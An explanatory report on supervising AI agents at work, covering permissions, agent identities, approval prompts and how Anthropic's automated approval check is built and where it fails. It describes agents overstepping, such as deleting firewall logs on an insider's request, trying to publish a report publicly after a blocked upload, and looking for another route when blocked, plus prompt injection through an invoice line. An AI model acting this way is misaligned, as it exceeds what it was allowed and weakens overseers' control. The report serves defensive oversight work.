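# How organizations supervise AI agents that do junior staff work

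## How does supervising an AI agent differ from supervising a junior employee?

An AI agent is a system that plans steps and acts through other software to reach a goal someone has set. It is built on a language model, which is software that learns from large amounts of text to interpret and write language. Companies now give agents work that junior staff used to do, such as writing code, repairing payment instructions and drafting budgets. Supervising an agent means limiting what it may do, checking what it produces and deciding who is responsible for the result.

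Managers already do all of this for junior staff, and much of the advice they get is to do the same for agents. *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025), from the American research organization RAND, recommends that leaders "onboard AI like a new hire" and record one human owner for each system. In *AI & Humans* (2026), the security researcher Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders also think that old management lessons carry over, noting that agents, much like people, do better with a clear objective, a specified output and set boundaries. This advice is sound for giving instructions but less useful for checking the work and assigning responsibility for it.

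### An agent that processes invoices

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary mid-sized firm whose finance department has an agent called Heath Ledger. When an invoice arrives, the agent extracts the vendor's name, the amount and the due date. It matches the invoice to a purchase order, the firm's record of what it agreed to buy, and drafts a short memo on anything that does not fit, such as a different price or an unusual quantity. For routine cases, it prepares a packet with a summary, links to the documents and a recommendation to approve, reject or hold.

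An agent of this kind runs in a loop. Software gives a language model the goal and the information gathered so far, and the model returns the next action. The software carries out that action, gives the model the result, and repeats the process until the work is finished or the agent reaches a limit. An action the agent takes in other software is called a tool call. Suppose an invoice comes in for 120 office chairs. One tool call searches the purchasing system and returns an order for 100. Another saves a memo about the difference, and a third sends it to the manager whose budget would pay. A chatbot could write the same memo, but a person would have to look up the order and send the memo.

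A permission is a rule that sets which systems, data and actions an agent may use. Heath Ledger may ask whoever submitted an invoice for missing documents, route the packet to the right manager and schedule the invoice for the next payment run without human involvement, but it may not release a payment. A manager has to sign off before money leaves the firm. This sign-off is a final review, which is a person's check of finished work before the firm uses, merges or sends it. The permission blocks a payment even when nobody is looking, while the final review works only if the manager notices the mismatch between 120 and 100.

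### How many firms use agents

The most detailed figures for 2026 come from McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on adopting AI. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people in May and June. At organizations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% of respondents reported "scaling" agents in at least one business function, meaning having moved past experiments and pilots, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organizations, the share stayed at 22%.

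Respondents most often reported using agents at scale in IT, knowledge management (organizing and finding a firm's internal information) and software engineering. Retailers and makers of consumer goods use agents most in marketing and sales, and advanced manufacturers use them in supply chains and production. In finance, over half of firms were experimenting with agents and around 21% were past the pilot stage, according to a 2026 global survey that the law firm Burges Salmon summarized in *An eye on AI in financial services*.

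Government statisticians mostly ask about AI of any kind. Every firm with an agent uses AI, so the share with agents should be no higher than their figures. In the US Census Bureau's fortnightly survey, 24.6% of all businesses reported using AI by early October 2026, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultant Kent Applied that charts the data. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, used the same survey to calculate a recent average of 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) puts virtual agents and chatbots in one category. It found that 19.2% of businesses use AI and that about 28% of those use virtual agents or chatbots, which is roughly one in twenty of all businesses.

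The share of large organizations scaling agents in McKinsey's survey is as high as the share using any AI in the Census Bureau's, which looks odd. Part of the explanation is that McKinsey's large organizations are bigger, since a company with $1 billion in revenue usually has far more than 250 employees. Another explanation, from ONS, Britain's statistics office, is that senior executives take a broad view of the firm, so surveys of them produce higher numbers than surveys that measure direct use by workers or particular functions. ONS found that 35% of British firms with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, and that only 10% of those users called their use extensive.

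Companies that sell AI report even higher figures. Genpact, which sells AI and outsourcing services, found that 79% of its respondents had agents in production, but only 20% said their organizations used them broadly and consistently (EconoTimes, *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking*, 2026). Agents are probably common in the largest companies and still unusual in most others.

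The 2025 surveys that Wiles and colleagues cite are now out of date. They put adoption at between 23% and 35% of organizations, with the higher figure coming from MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG's *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise*. The surveys' samples and questions differ too much to calculate a growth rate from them.

### Delegation and the right to approve

Economists studied the difficulties of delegation long before AI. The basic one is that the worker knows more about the work than the boss does. A clerk who has processed a stack of invoices knows which figures were hard to read and which suppliers never answered the phone. The boss can find this out, but that takes time, and a boss who repeats every step gains nothing by delegating. So bosses check some of the work and rely on pay, promotion and the threat of dismissal to keep workers honest in the rest.

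In 1997 Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to approve or refuse, from real authority, effective control over what happens, which comes from initiative and information. A boss with the right to overrule every recommendation may still accept nearly all of them, because the worker knows more and an uninformed veto could make things worse. Wiles and colleagues apply this distinction to AI.

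The manager in the invoice example has formal authority over every payment, and has real authority too if they open the invoice and the purchase order and compare them. If they just read the summary and approve the payment as recommended, the agent has in effect made the decision. The firm's records may look identical in the two cases, since both contain a manager's approval, so a sign-off is poor evidence that anyone has supervised the work.

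All of this applies equally to a human clerk who prepares the packet, but the boss's other means of control change when the clerk is software.

### Where the comparison with a junior fails

A firm can't discipline an AI agent as it would a junior employee. It can reward a junior, retrain them, move them to other work or dismiss them, and a junior who knows this has a reason to be careful when nobody is checking. The AI agent Heath Ledger gets monthly performance reviews, but a bad one has no consequences for it. "It's not like we're going to penalize the AI", one manager told Wiles and colleagues. The firm can rewrite the agent's instructions, remove permissions or switch to another model after something goes wrong, but the threat of these changes doesn't make the agent more careful. An agent also can't be liable for a loss, so enforceable responsibility stays with people and organizations,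 even though some managers in the researchers' experiment shifted blame toward the system.

Agents work too fast for a person to follow the work as it happens. Schneier and Sanders say agents can retry tasks in milliseconds, which may be true of a single software action, but minutes is more realistic for a whole piece of work. In The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), Jessica Rusu, chief data officer at Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, named "the ability for something to be done at pace" as the primary new risk of agents. A junior works slowly enough that only so much wrong work can pile up before someone looks at it, but with an agent it piles up quickly. As an invented example, if an agent prepares 400 packets a day and a proper check takes three minutes, the manager needs 20 hours to review one day's output.

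A firm can also copy an agent. Schneier and Sanders note that agentic systems can enlist as many AI workers as a job needs and start them immediately, without the weeks a new hire takes to settle in. But ten copies of one agent with the same instructions are likely to repeat the same mistake on every invoice that triggers it, whereas ten juniors who misunderstand a tax rule will probably misunderstand it in different ways, and some of them will ask. Having identical copies also helps the supervisor, who can send one corrected instruction to all ten at once.

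The last difference is that a manager can infer less from an agent's good work than from a junior's. A manager who sees a junior handle difficult invoices well can reasonably trust them with easy ones, but an agent may be strong at one task and weak at another that looks much like it. Researchers call this the "jagged frontier". Tsipursky's *The AI management advantage will decide the next productivity race* describes the field experiment behind the phrase, in which 758 BCG consultants did tasks with or without GPT-4, a model from 2023. On tasks within the model's range, consultants who used it finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that was more than 40% higher in quality. On one task outside that range, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than consultants who worked without it.

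Models have improved greatly since then, so those percentages do not show how well current agents perform. Managers still face the same difficulty, because an agent's record on typed invoices does not show how well it handles credit notes. That record can also become outdated suddenly. Schneier and Sanders expect the abilities and behavior of AI team members to change much faster than those of people, and a firm that switches to a new model has to work out again how far to trust the agent, as it would with a new employee.

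Supervisors can have software log every tool call an AI agent makes, whereas no firm has a complete record of what a junior clerk did all day. Properly enforced permissions also bind the agent at times when a clerk might agree to an exception, such as late on a Friday. But the log helps only if someone takes the time to read it.

### When delegation pays

The cost of the boss's time leads to a rule for deciding what to hand over. Tsipursky puts it in words: handing a task to AI makes sense if it should save more than the time people then spend on giving instructions, reviewing and fixing the result, and fitting it into the rest of their work. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, builds a related rule in One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*, starting from how long the task would take a person and how likely the AI is to succeed. A simple version that keeps the cost of mistakes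 in view is this. Delegation pays if

time to do the task oneself > time to instruct + time to check + (chance of a missed error × cost of that error).

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose a task takes a manager 60 minutes, while instructing the agent takes 5 minutes and checking its work takes 15. The check leaves a 5% chance of a missed error, which would take 240 minutes to fix, so missed errors add an expected 12 minutes (5% of 240). Delegating therefore takes an expected 5 + 15 + 12 = 32 minutes, which saves 28.

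If the manager skips the check and the chance of a missed error rises to 20%, the expected time lost to errors rises to 48 minutes and the total to 53. Delegating is still faster than doing the task by hand, but only by 7 minutes. The check takes 15 minutes and reduces the expected time lost to errors by 36.

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how much time would be lost to an error. With these numbers, delegating with and without a check both take 25 minutes in all when an error means 100 minutes of lost time. Below that, checking wastes time. Above 275 minutes, unchecked delegation is worse than doing the task oneself, and above 800 minutes, so is checked delegation. The division of work in the invoice example fits this reasoning. If Heath Ledger asks a supplier for a document that the firm already has, someone has to apologize, but if it pays the wrong supplier, the firm may never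 recover the money. The manager's check therefore belongs at the release of the payment.

The formula does not include the agent's working time. OpenAI, which sells AI models, reported that they could complete some professional tasks roughly 100 times faster and cheaper than experts, but warned that the figures left out human oversight, repeated attempts and integration into real workplaces, as Tsipursky notes. An agent that finishes in ten seconds instead of ten minutes may return the work sooner, but the manager still has 15 minutes of checking to do. Retries can add to the load if a person has to compare the versions.

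The simple rule leaves out the time spent correcting the errors that the check catches. In the invented example, the check lowers the error rate from 20% to 5%, so it catches an error in 15% of tasks. If each correction takes 20 minutes, this adds an average of 3 minutes per task. The rule also leaves out the cost of running the agent. About one in ten respondents to the survey by Tinkoff and colleagues said that costs had constrained their organization's use of agents.

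The chance of a missed error is the hardest number to obtain. A manager learns a junior's weaknesses over months of small mistakes. For an agent, the firm has to measure the error rate separately for each kind of task, which means checking a lot of work thoroughly before deciding to check less, and measuring again when the model changes. Averages can also mislead where a single error can be very large. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an error that uses up 100,000 minutes, about ten months of one person's working time, adds 100 minutes to the expected time for every task. That alone makes the 60-minute task not worth delegating, unless the agent's permissions prevent it from taking the dangerous action.

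## What is an agent allowed to touch, and under whose name does it act?

Permissions are attached to accounts. When the invoice agent requests an order from the purchasing system, the system looks up which account sent the request and what that account may do. This lookup is the same for people and programs, so a firm that wants to limit an agent first has to decide which account the agent uses.

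### Three kinds of login

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use the login of the person who started it. If a finance manager starts the invoice agent with their own login, it can open every system the manager can, and the log lists its actions under the manager's name. An auditor who later finds a changed supplier record can't tell from the log which of them changed it. The agent can also release payments, because the manager can. The firm may have instructed the agent never to do this, but the agent's permissions don't prevent it.

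A shared service account is a login that several programs use. If one of them changes a supplier record, the log might show that "finance-automation" made the change, but not which program did it or who asked for it. The account needs every permission that any of its programs needs, so if a payroll script on the account can read salaries, an invoice agent using it can too. If the agent misbehaves, the firm can't disable the account without also stopping payroll.

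The third option is to give the agent its own identity, with a login and record separate from those of the person who started it. The log then distinguishes the agent's actions from the manager's, and the firm can cancel the agent's access without affecting anyone else. It still helps to know who the agent was working for. A draft paper from the US standards agency NIST, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes linking agents to specific users as well as logging actions under the agent's identity. An entry for the 120 chairs would then show that the invoice agent saved the memo while acting for the purchasing manager.

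A separate identity does little good if its permissions are too broad. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, describes an imaginary procurement agent with wide access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments with the agent's privileges. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent appears to have done everything. Security specialists call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which someone uses a program's permissions to do what they aren't allowed to do themselves. A borrowed login gives some protection, since an agent running as a junior clerk can do only what the clerk can.

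Many firms mix these arrangements. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a January survey of 228 IT and security professionals. In it, 43% said their organizations used shared service accounts for agents, and 31% said they let agents work under a person's identity. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) adds that 36% gave agents a dedicated identity and 52% used an application or workload identity, which is a login for a piece of software and may or may not belong to a single agent. Aembit, which sells software for managing agents' access, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so there is reason to be cautious about its more alarming results, such as the 74% who said agents often get more access than they need.

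### Layers of restriction

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several overlapping controls, so that no single failure is enough to cause harm. They also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken strictly, that advice would exclude much of a finance department's work. For firms that use agents for such work anyway, the restrictions range from keeping the agent away from live systems to controlling what it does inside them.

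A sandbox is a closed computing environment where an agent's mistakes cannot reach live systems. The finance team could fill one with last quarter's invoices, a copy of the purchase orders and a mail program that doesn't deliver messages. The team could then compare the agent's recommendations with what staff decided at the time. If the agent recommended paying for 120 chairs when the order was for 100, nobody would lose any money.

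After that, the agent might move to a test version of the accounting system, separate from the production system, the live software and data that customers or staff depend on. The separation works only if the agent's test login can't open the production system. A live password left in a test file could undo it, because an agent trying to finish its task might find and use the password. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests increasing an agent's access in phases and reducing it again after failures. The invoice agent could start by reading live invoices, and be allowed to schedule them for payment only after its memos had proved reliable.

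Once the agent is working on live data, least privilege applies, meaning that a worker or program gets only the access its task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate gives examples of agents that break this rule, such as a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The invoice agent doesn't need permission to edit suppliers' bank details, which is the change a fraudster would most want it to make.

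Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software. A conventional accounting program follows the same steps every time, but an agent investigating a price difference might have good reason to look at the contract, old emails or the supplier's website. Booth and colleagues ask how to set the minimum when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", and leave the question open. If the firm grants too little access, the agent will keep handing cases back to staff, who will be tempted to ask for wider permissions. Permissions can also go out of date while the agent is running. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a customer support agent relies on saved access decisions after an attacker has taken over one of its components. Checking permissions again at each request would give the firm a chance to stop the attack.

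A credential is a password, key or digital token that proves which account a program is using. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends replacing permanent credentials with ones that expire when the job is complete. If the invoice agent gets a new token for each batch of invoices, a thief who copies one cannot use it the next day. Expiry protects less well against the agent's own mistakes, since a fast agent can do plenty of damage before a ten-minute token expires. Akeyless' *2026 AI Agent Identity Security Survey* (2026), from a company that sells credential management, found that every organization it surveyed used some persistent credentials for agents and only 45% used any short-lived ones. In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse.

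Firms can also list individual actions. An allow list names what an agent may do and blocks everything else, including any action the finance team forgot to consider. A deny list blocks only the actions it names, so it lets a forgotten one through. An allow list for the invoice agent might include searching for orders, saving memos and sending them to budget managers, but it would leave out deleting records.

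Either list belongs in the software that carries out the tool calls. Written instructions to the agent are weaker, because an invoice could contain a line saying to mark the bill as approved, and the model might follow it. This attack is called prompt injection. The model can also cause harm by doing what a user asks. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has broad write access, so it deletes the logs, even though the insider is not in the IT group that should control them. A rule in the software against deleting logs would have blocked that part of the request.

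Limits can apply to the money an agent commits or the computing power it uses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the invoice agent may schedule payments of up to $5,000 each. If it processes 400 invoices a day, it could still schedule $2 million a day, so it needs a daily limit as well, though neither limit would stop a single fraudulent invoice for $4,900. A limit on computing power can keep agents from straining the system when they get stuck in a loop of planning and handing tasks to each other.

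Finally, a firm can reserve some actions for people. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends human approval before any high-impact action, and says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. It also recommends holding requests to delete logs until a person has reviewed them. For the invoice agent, the reserved actions would include releasing payments and changing bank details. These actions should require a login that the agent does not have. If the agent uses the manager's login, the accounting system cannot distinguish the manager's approval from the agent's.

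### Settings at Nuro, Gusto and Garner Health

The most specific accounts of companies' settings come from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how three customers use the agent. Anthropic chose the customers and published the accounts to promote auto mode, a feature in which a second model, instead of a person, allows or blocks each action. The accounts are useful because they also describe the other restrictions that the customers put around this automated check.

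At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers use their settings to block the most dangerous commands outright, such as the recursive delete, which removes a folder and everything inside it. The automated check applies only to what these rules don't cover. Kai Zhou, a staff software engineer, uses auto mode for all his own coding, often with three or four sessions running at once. But when the agent reviews a colleague's pull request (a proposed change to the shared code), Zhou reads each review before it goes out.

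Gusto, which makes software for small and medium-sized businesses, sends its agents' traffic through a governed proxy, which is software that sits between the agents and their tools. The traffic uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. The proxy inspects prompts and controls access to tools, so it can limit an agent before the automated check makes any decision. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, turns auto mode off when working on production infrastructure and verifies each tool call by hand. Vorwerck presents this as Kunsman's own practice and doesn't mention a company rule requiring it.

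Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 employees and connected it to core systems, including those for sales, customer support and data. Its engineers follow a standard process for agent work, and the company collects data on how they use it. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering, set auto mode in his own configuration not to approve actions that communicate with other people, such as emails and Slack messages. Other teams make the check stricter or looser to suit their work. Before auto mode, Garner maintained lists of approved commands by hand. Magnussen found this tedious, partly because the lists kept blocking commands that engineers had chained together.

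Zhou and Magnussen both keep communication with colleagues under human control. This makes sense because a sent message is harder to undo than a bad code change on a test branch. By the same reasoning, the invoice agent could save a memo freely but would need more care before emailing a supplier. The accounts don't include error rates or specify whose logins the agents use, so they show what a careful configuration can look like but not how well it works.

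### Registries and standards

A firm has to know which agents it has before it can restrict them, and software companies now sell registries that keep track of them. Microsoft's *Agent Registry convergence* describes the registry in its Agent 365 product as an inventory of all agents in an organization, including those from other companies. According to Microsoft, the Entra registry it replaces records agents' capabilities, their identities, and the blueprints administrators use to create new identities.

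A walkthrough by the security company Semperis lists the basic fields in a Microsoft registration: the agent's name, its identity, its owners, who created it, and the dates of creation and last change. The registry creates the record even if the identity field is left empty. An agent can therefore appear in the registry while running on a borrowed or shared login, and a complete list of agents does not mean the firm has restricted them.

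OpenAI launched a competing platform, Frontier, in February 2026. It gives each agent a defined identity and explicit permissions, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026). On its page, quoted in TechInformed's *OpenAI launches Frontier to manage enterprise AI agents*, OpenAI promises that firms can limit access "to exactly what each task requires" and trace agents' actions through detailed logs. OpenAI's page, like Microsoft's, describes what the product can do if customers set it up properly.

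A registry restricts agents only if other systems check it before granting access. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends refusing access to any unregistered agent or cryptographic key, and regularly comparing the registry with the agents actually running. These checks would still miss an unregistered agent that uses an employee's login, because its requests would appear to come from the employee.

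Common standards for agent identity are still in development. In their NIST draft, Booth and colleagues consider adapting existing standards, including OAuth, which lets one program use another on someone's behalf without getting that person's password. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November NIST talk. NIST has also begun a series of blog posts on agent identity, including *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), on why agents need a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The project to demonstrate a working system was still being planned when Galluzzo's talk was announced.

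### Treating models as insider risks

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a broader case for these controls, arguing that companies should treat advanced models as insider risks (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). Security teams use that term for people who could do harm with access they legitimately hold. A model need not be malicious to pose this risk, because anyone with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. Companies already manage this risk in staff by establishing identity, limiting privileges, logging activity and setting boundaries.

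Nadella's main point is that these controls should sit outside the model. Engineers can't trace a model's behavior to its training data or internal settings the way they can trace traditional software's behavior to particular lines of code. A firm therefore can't rely on inspecting the model, or on its maker's assurances, to know what it will do. He also wants tamper-proof records of every meaningful action, audits that don't depend on the model under review, and an "emergency brake" that lets an authorized person stop a model mid-task.

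Microsoft has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells Agent 365 for $15 per user a month. But the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, which sell no such product, had recommended much the same controls in May, including live monitoring and the ability to interrupt an agent during a task. The threat of dismissal does not deter an agent, so organizations have to rely more on technical limits than they do with human insiders.

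How well a firm can shut down an agent in an emergency also depends on whose login the agent uses. A firm can disable an agent's own identity and leave everything else running, but if the agent uses a manager's login, disabling it locks the manager out too. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 49% of organizations said they would contain an agent by disabling its identity or revoking its tokens. Only 33% said they could change its access policies in real time, which would let them remove one dangerous permission without stopping the rest of the work.

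### How many firms restrict their agents

Many sources advise firms to list their agents and limit their access, but there is little independent evidence of how many firms do so. Some of the best comes from APRA (2026), Australia's financial regulator, which examined a selection of large banks, insurers and pension funds in late 2025. It found that their systems for managing identity and access had not yet adjusted to AI agents. When staff used AI tools outside approved controls, many firms relied on written policy or on detecting problems afterwards instead of preventing them with technical restrictions. APRA expects firms to keep an inventory of their AI tools and uses, but doesn't report how many have one.

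The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, surveyed more than 500 security professionals in 2026 and found that 74% of organizations used agents or other automations that need credentials, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*. ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* reports that about 5% of security leaders did not know whether their organizations were running agents, and even those who knew may not have had a list of them.

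Companies that sell identity software report larger gaps. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) surveyed more than 300 security executives and found that fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were, what those agents could access or what they were authorized to do. In Delinea's *2026 Identity Security Report* (2026), 82% of organizations were very confident that they could find the non-human logins with access to their production systems, but fewer than a third checked in real time how those logins were used. Non-human logins include those of agents and many older programs. The Cloud Security Alliance's survey found a similar gap: 57% of respondents had moderate or high confidence that their agents' access was appropriate, but only 22% said their organizations applied access rules to agents very consistently.

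## Does approving each action catch dangerous ones?

Permissions block some actions, but the actions they allow can still do damage. An invoice agent that may email suppliers can email the wrong one. A common further safeguard is the approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. But people approve almost everything, and when Anthropic tested them with dangerous commands, they approved most of those too.

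### Approval prompts and approval fatigue

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Users could allow the action, refuse it, or tell the software not to ask again about similar commands. If the invoice agent worked this way and needed approval for three actions per invoice, the manager would get 1,200 prompts on a day with 400 invoices. Reviewing them for ten seconds each would take over three hours.

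Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many approval prompts. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that reviewers of agents' finished code also gradually approve more and scrutinize less. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit or time pressure, and a firm that treats it as proof of the agent's reliability could widen the agent's permissions without good reason.

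Many users turn off some or all approval prompts instead of reviewing each action. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule approving some commands in advance, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic counted 5% who allowed any command and another 43% whose rules allowed anything run through a language such as Python, which permits almost as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off.

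*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with users' review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information to judge the action. A few cases had both problems.

Users approve 97% of the prompts they get. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had reported 93% in March. These rates don't prove that users are careless, since most actions are harmless. If 3% of actions were bad, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. To judge how well approval works, an organization needs to know whether users refuse the dangerous actions, and one way to find out is to plant some.

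### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic tested this in a study published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran whatever the tester chose. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode's automated approval check.

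The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the check stopped 937 (89%). The check stopped 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that the check allowed. The other numbers in this table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
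| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command could run only when both the person and the check allowed it, 943 commands would be stopped, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the check therefore raises detection by about half a percentage point. That is one extra stop for every 175 or so sessions with a dangerous command, and staff would have to answer all the other prompts in those sessions to get it. Most ordinary sessions contain no such command, so in practice staff would have to answer many more prompts for each extra stop.

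People were also worse than usual at catching what the check missed. They refused 13.6% of commands overall, but only 6 of the 116 that the check allowed. If their refusals had been unrelated to the check's, they would have refused about 16. This is discouraging for firms that keep a person in the process to catch what the check misses.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's detection rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, although some of the drop could come from testers who click quickly and so get through more prompts. But fatigue can't be the main reason for the misses, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even when they were fresh. On these figures, cutting the number of prompts would only bring detection back to about 17%.

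Anthropic sells the check and published the study to explain why it was making the check the default. The testers weren't protecting their own systems. An engineer guarding a company's database would probably look harder, but would have to do more than six times as well as the testers to match the check. The published results for this test also leave out how many harmless commands the check blocked, which matters because a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. In Anthropic's March tests, which used a different set of actions, the check blocked only 0.4% of harmless ones, which is somewhat reassuring.

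People did much better in an independent experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). The 34 participants who approved actions one at a time each saw seven that went beyond what they had asked for. They refused about 60% of these and let through 40.3%. Someone who has already caught two or three such actions may start looking for the next, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among routine ones. The actions also differed, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but 13.6% is clearly not a fixed limit on what people can catch.

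In the same experiment, other participants wrote rules for the agent in advance. In the initial sample, these rules and any later prompts together blocked 25 percentage points more overreach than prompts alone. Only 16 people were in the rule-writing group, though, and the plausible range was 10 to 40 points. When their rules didn't settle whether to allow an action and a prompt appeared, rule-writers in the full sample approved about two-thirds of the overreaching actions. Their rules had already removed many of the other actions, so this rate doesn't show that writing rules made them careless. The results do suggest that a person's judgment is more useful before the work starts than during it.

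### Plans and single actions

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual actions, which Anthropic takes as a sign that users examine plans more closely.

Users can probably judge a plan more easily than a single action, because a plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, while the user still has the goal in mind and has no half-finished work to protect. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and concludes that plans and previews of file changes give people the most information, and that a raw command on a single line gives them the least. Most approval prompts show a raw command. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but a user who approves it allows whatever code the script contains.

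But a plan also contains many actions, and that alone could produce the gap. If a user objects to 3% of actions, and the objections are independent, a 16-action plan has a 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%, chance of including at least one objectionable action. The user would then reject as many plans as Anthropic observed, even if they reviewed plans no more carefully than single actions. Users can also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. Anthropic planted its dangerous commands only in single-action prompts, so its study did not measure how often users catch them in plans.

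People can also defer to an agent on large decisions. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 professional analysts a coding agent and a realistic statistical problem. For each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favor. On the analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. A reviewer who follows the agent this often adds little independent judgment, although following it wasn't a mistake here because either option was defensible.

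Even so, a finance manager would find it easier to judge a plan than 1,200 separate requests. A plan might be to hold any invoice that differs from its order by more than 5% and ask the budget manager about it. The finance manager could see that this is too strict for stationery, which would be hard to notice from a series of prompts to save memos. But a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will stick to it, so someone or something still has to check the actions. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* reported agents that did more than asked while staying within their permissions.

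### How the automated check decides

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes how Claude Code decides whether to allow an action. Claude Code first applies the rules that the user or firm has written, then allows most actions that only read information or edit files in the project folder. Nearly everything else goes to the check, including most commands, web requests and actions in connected services.

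The check evaluates what an action would do and whether the user authorized it. If an agent writes commands to a file and then runs the file, the check has to assess the commands inside. Asking the agent to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work in a code project) doesn't authorize it to delete a batch of them. A limit the user states in conversation, such as an instruction to wait for review before releasing software, is also a reason to block an action. These limits can be lost when the agent's software shortens a long conversation, so a firm that depends on one should write it as a fixed rule.

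Anthropic's check receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to get a bad action approved, and the results so that instructions hidden in a file or web page can't influence the check directly. As a result, if an agent tries to cancel a computing job that the user never named, the check can't determine whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

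Each action first goes through a quick filter that leans toward blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews it again, reasoning before it decides. In Anthropic's March tests, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second review reduced this to 0.4%. But it also let more bad actions through. Among 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the filter alone missed 6.6%, while the full check missed 17%, or about nine.

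In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. One user asked the agent to tidy up a pull request, and the check counted this as consent to overwrite the code's history. Users should judge such cases better than the check does, because they know what they meant.

By default, the check blocks releases to production systems, mass deletion of cloud storage, grants of access to other accounts and merges of code that no person has approved. Users can clear many of these blocks by asking for the exact action. Anthropic designed the check never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and firms can add other actions that it must always block. To take one of these actions, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an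 internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The check blocked this, so the user could decide what to do next.

When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user gets approval prompts again, and the check resumes once they approve the prompted action. The prompts therefore appear just when the agent has repeatedly run into its limits, which is a bad time to approve by habit. If the agent is running unattended, it skips the blocked action and continues with the rest of its work.

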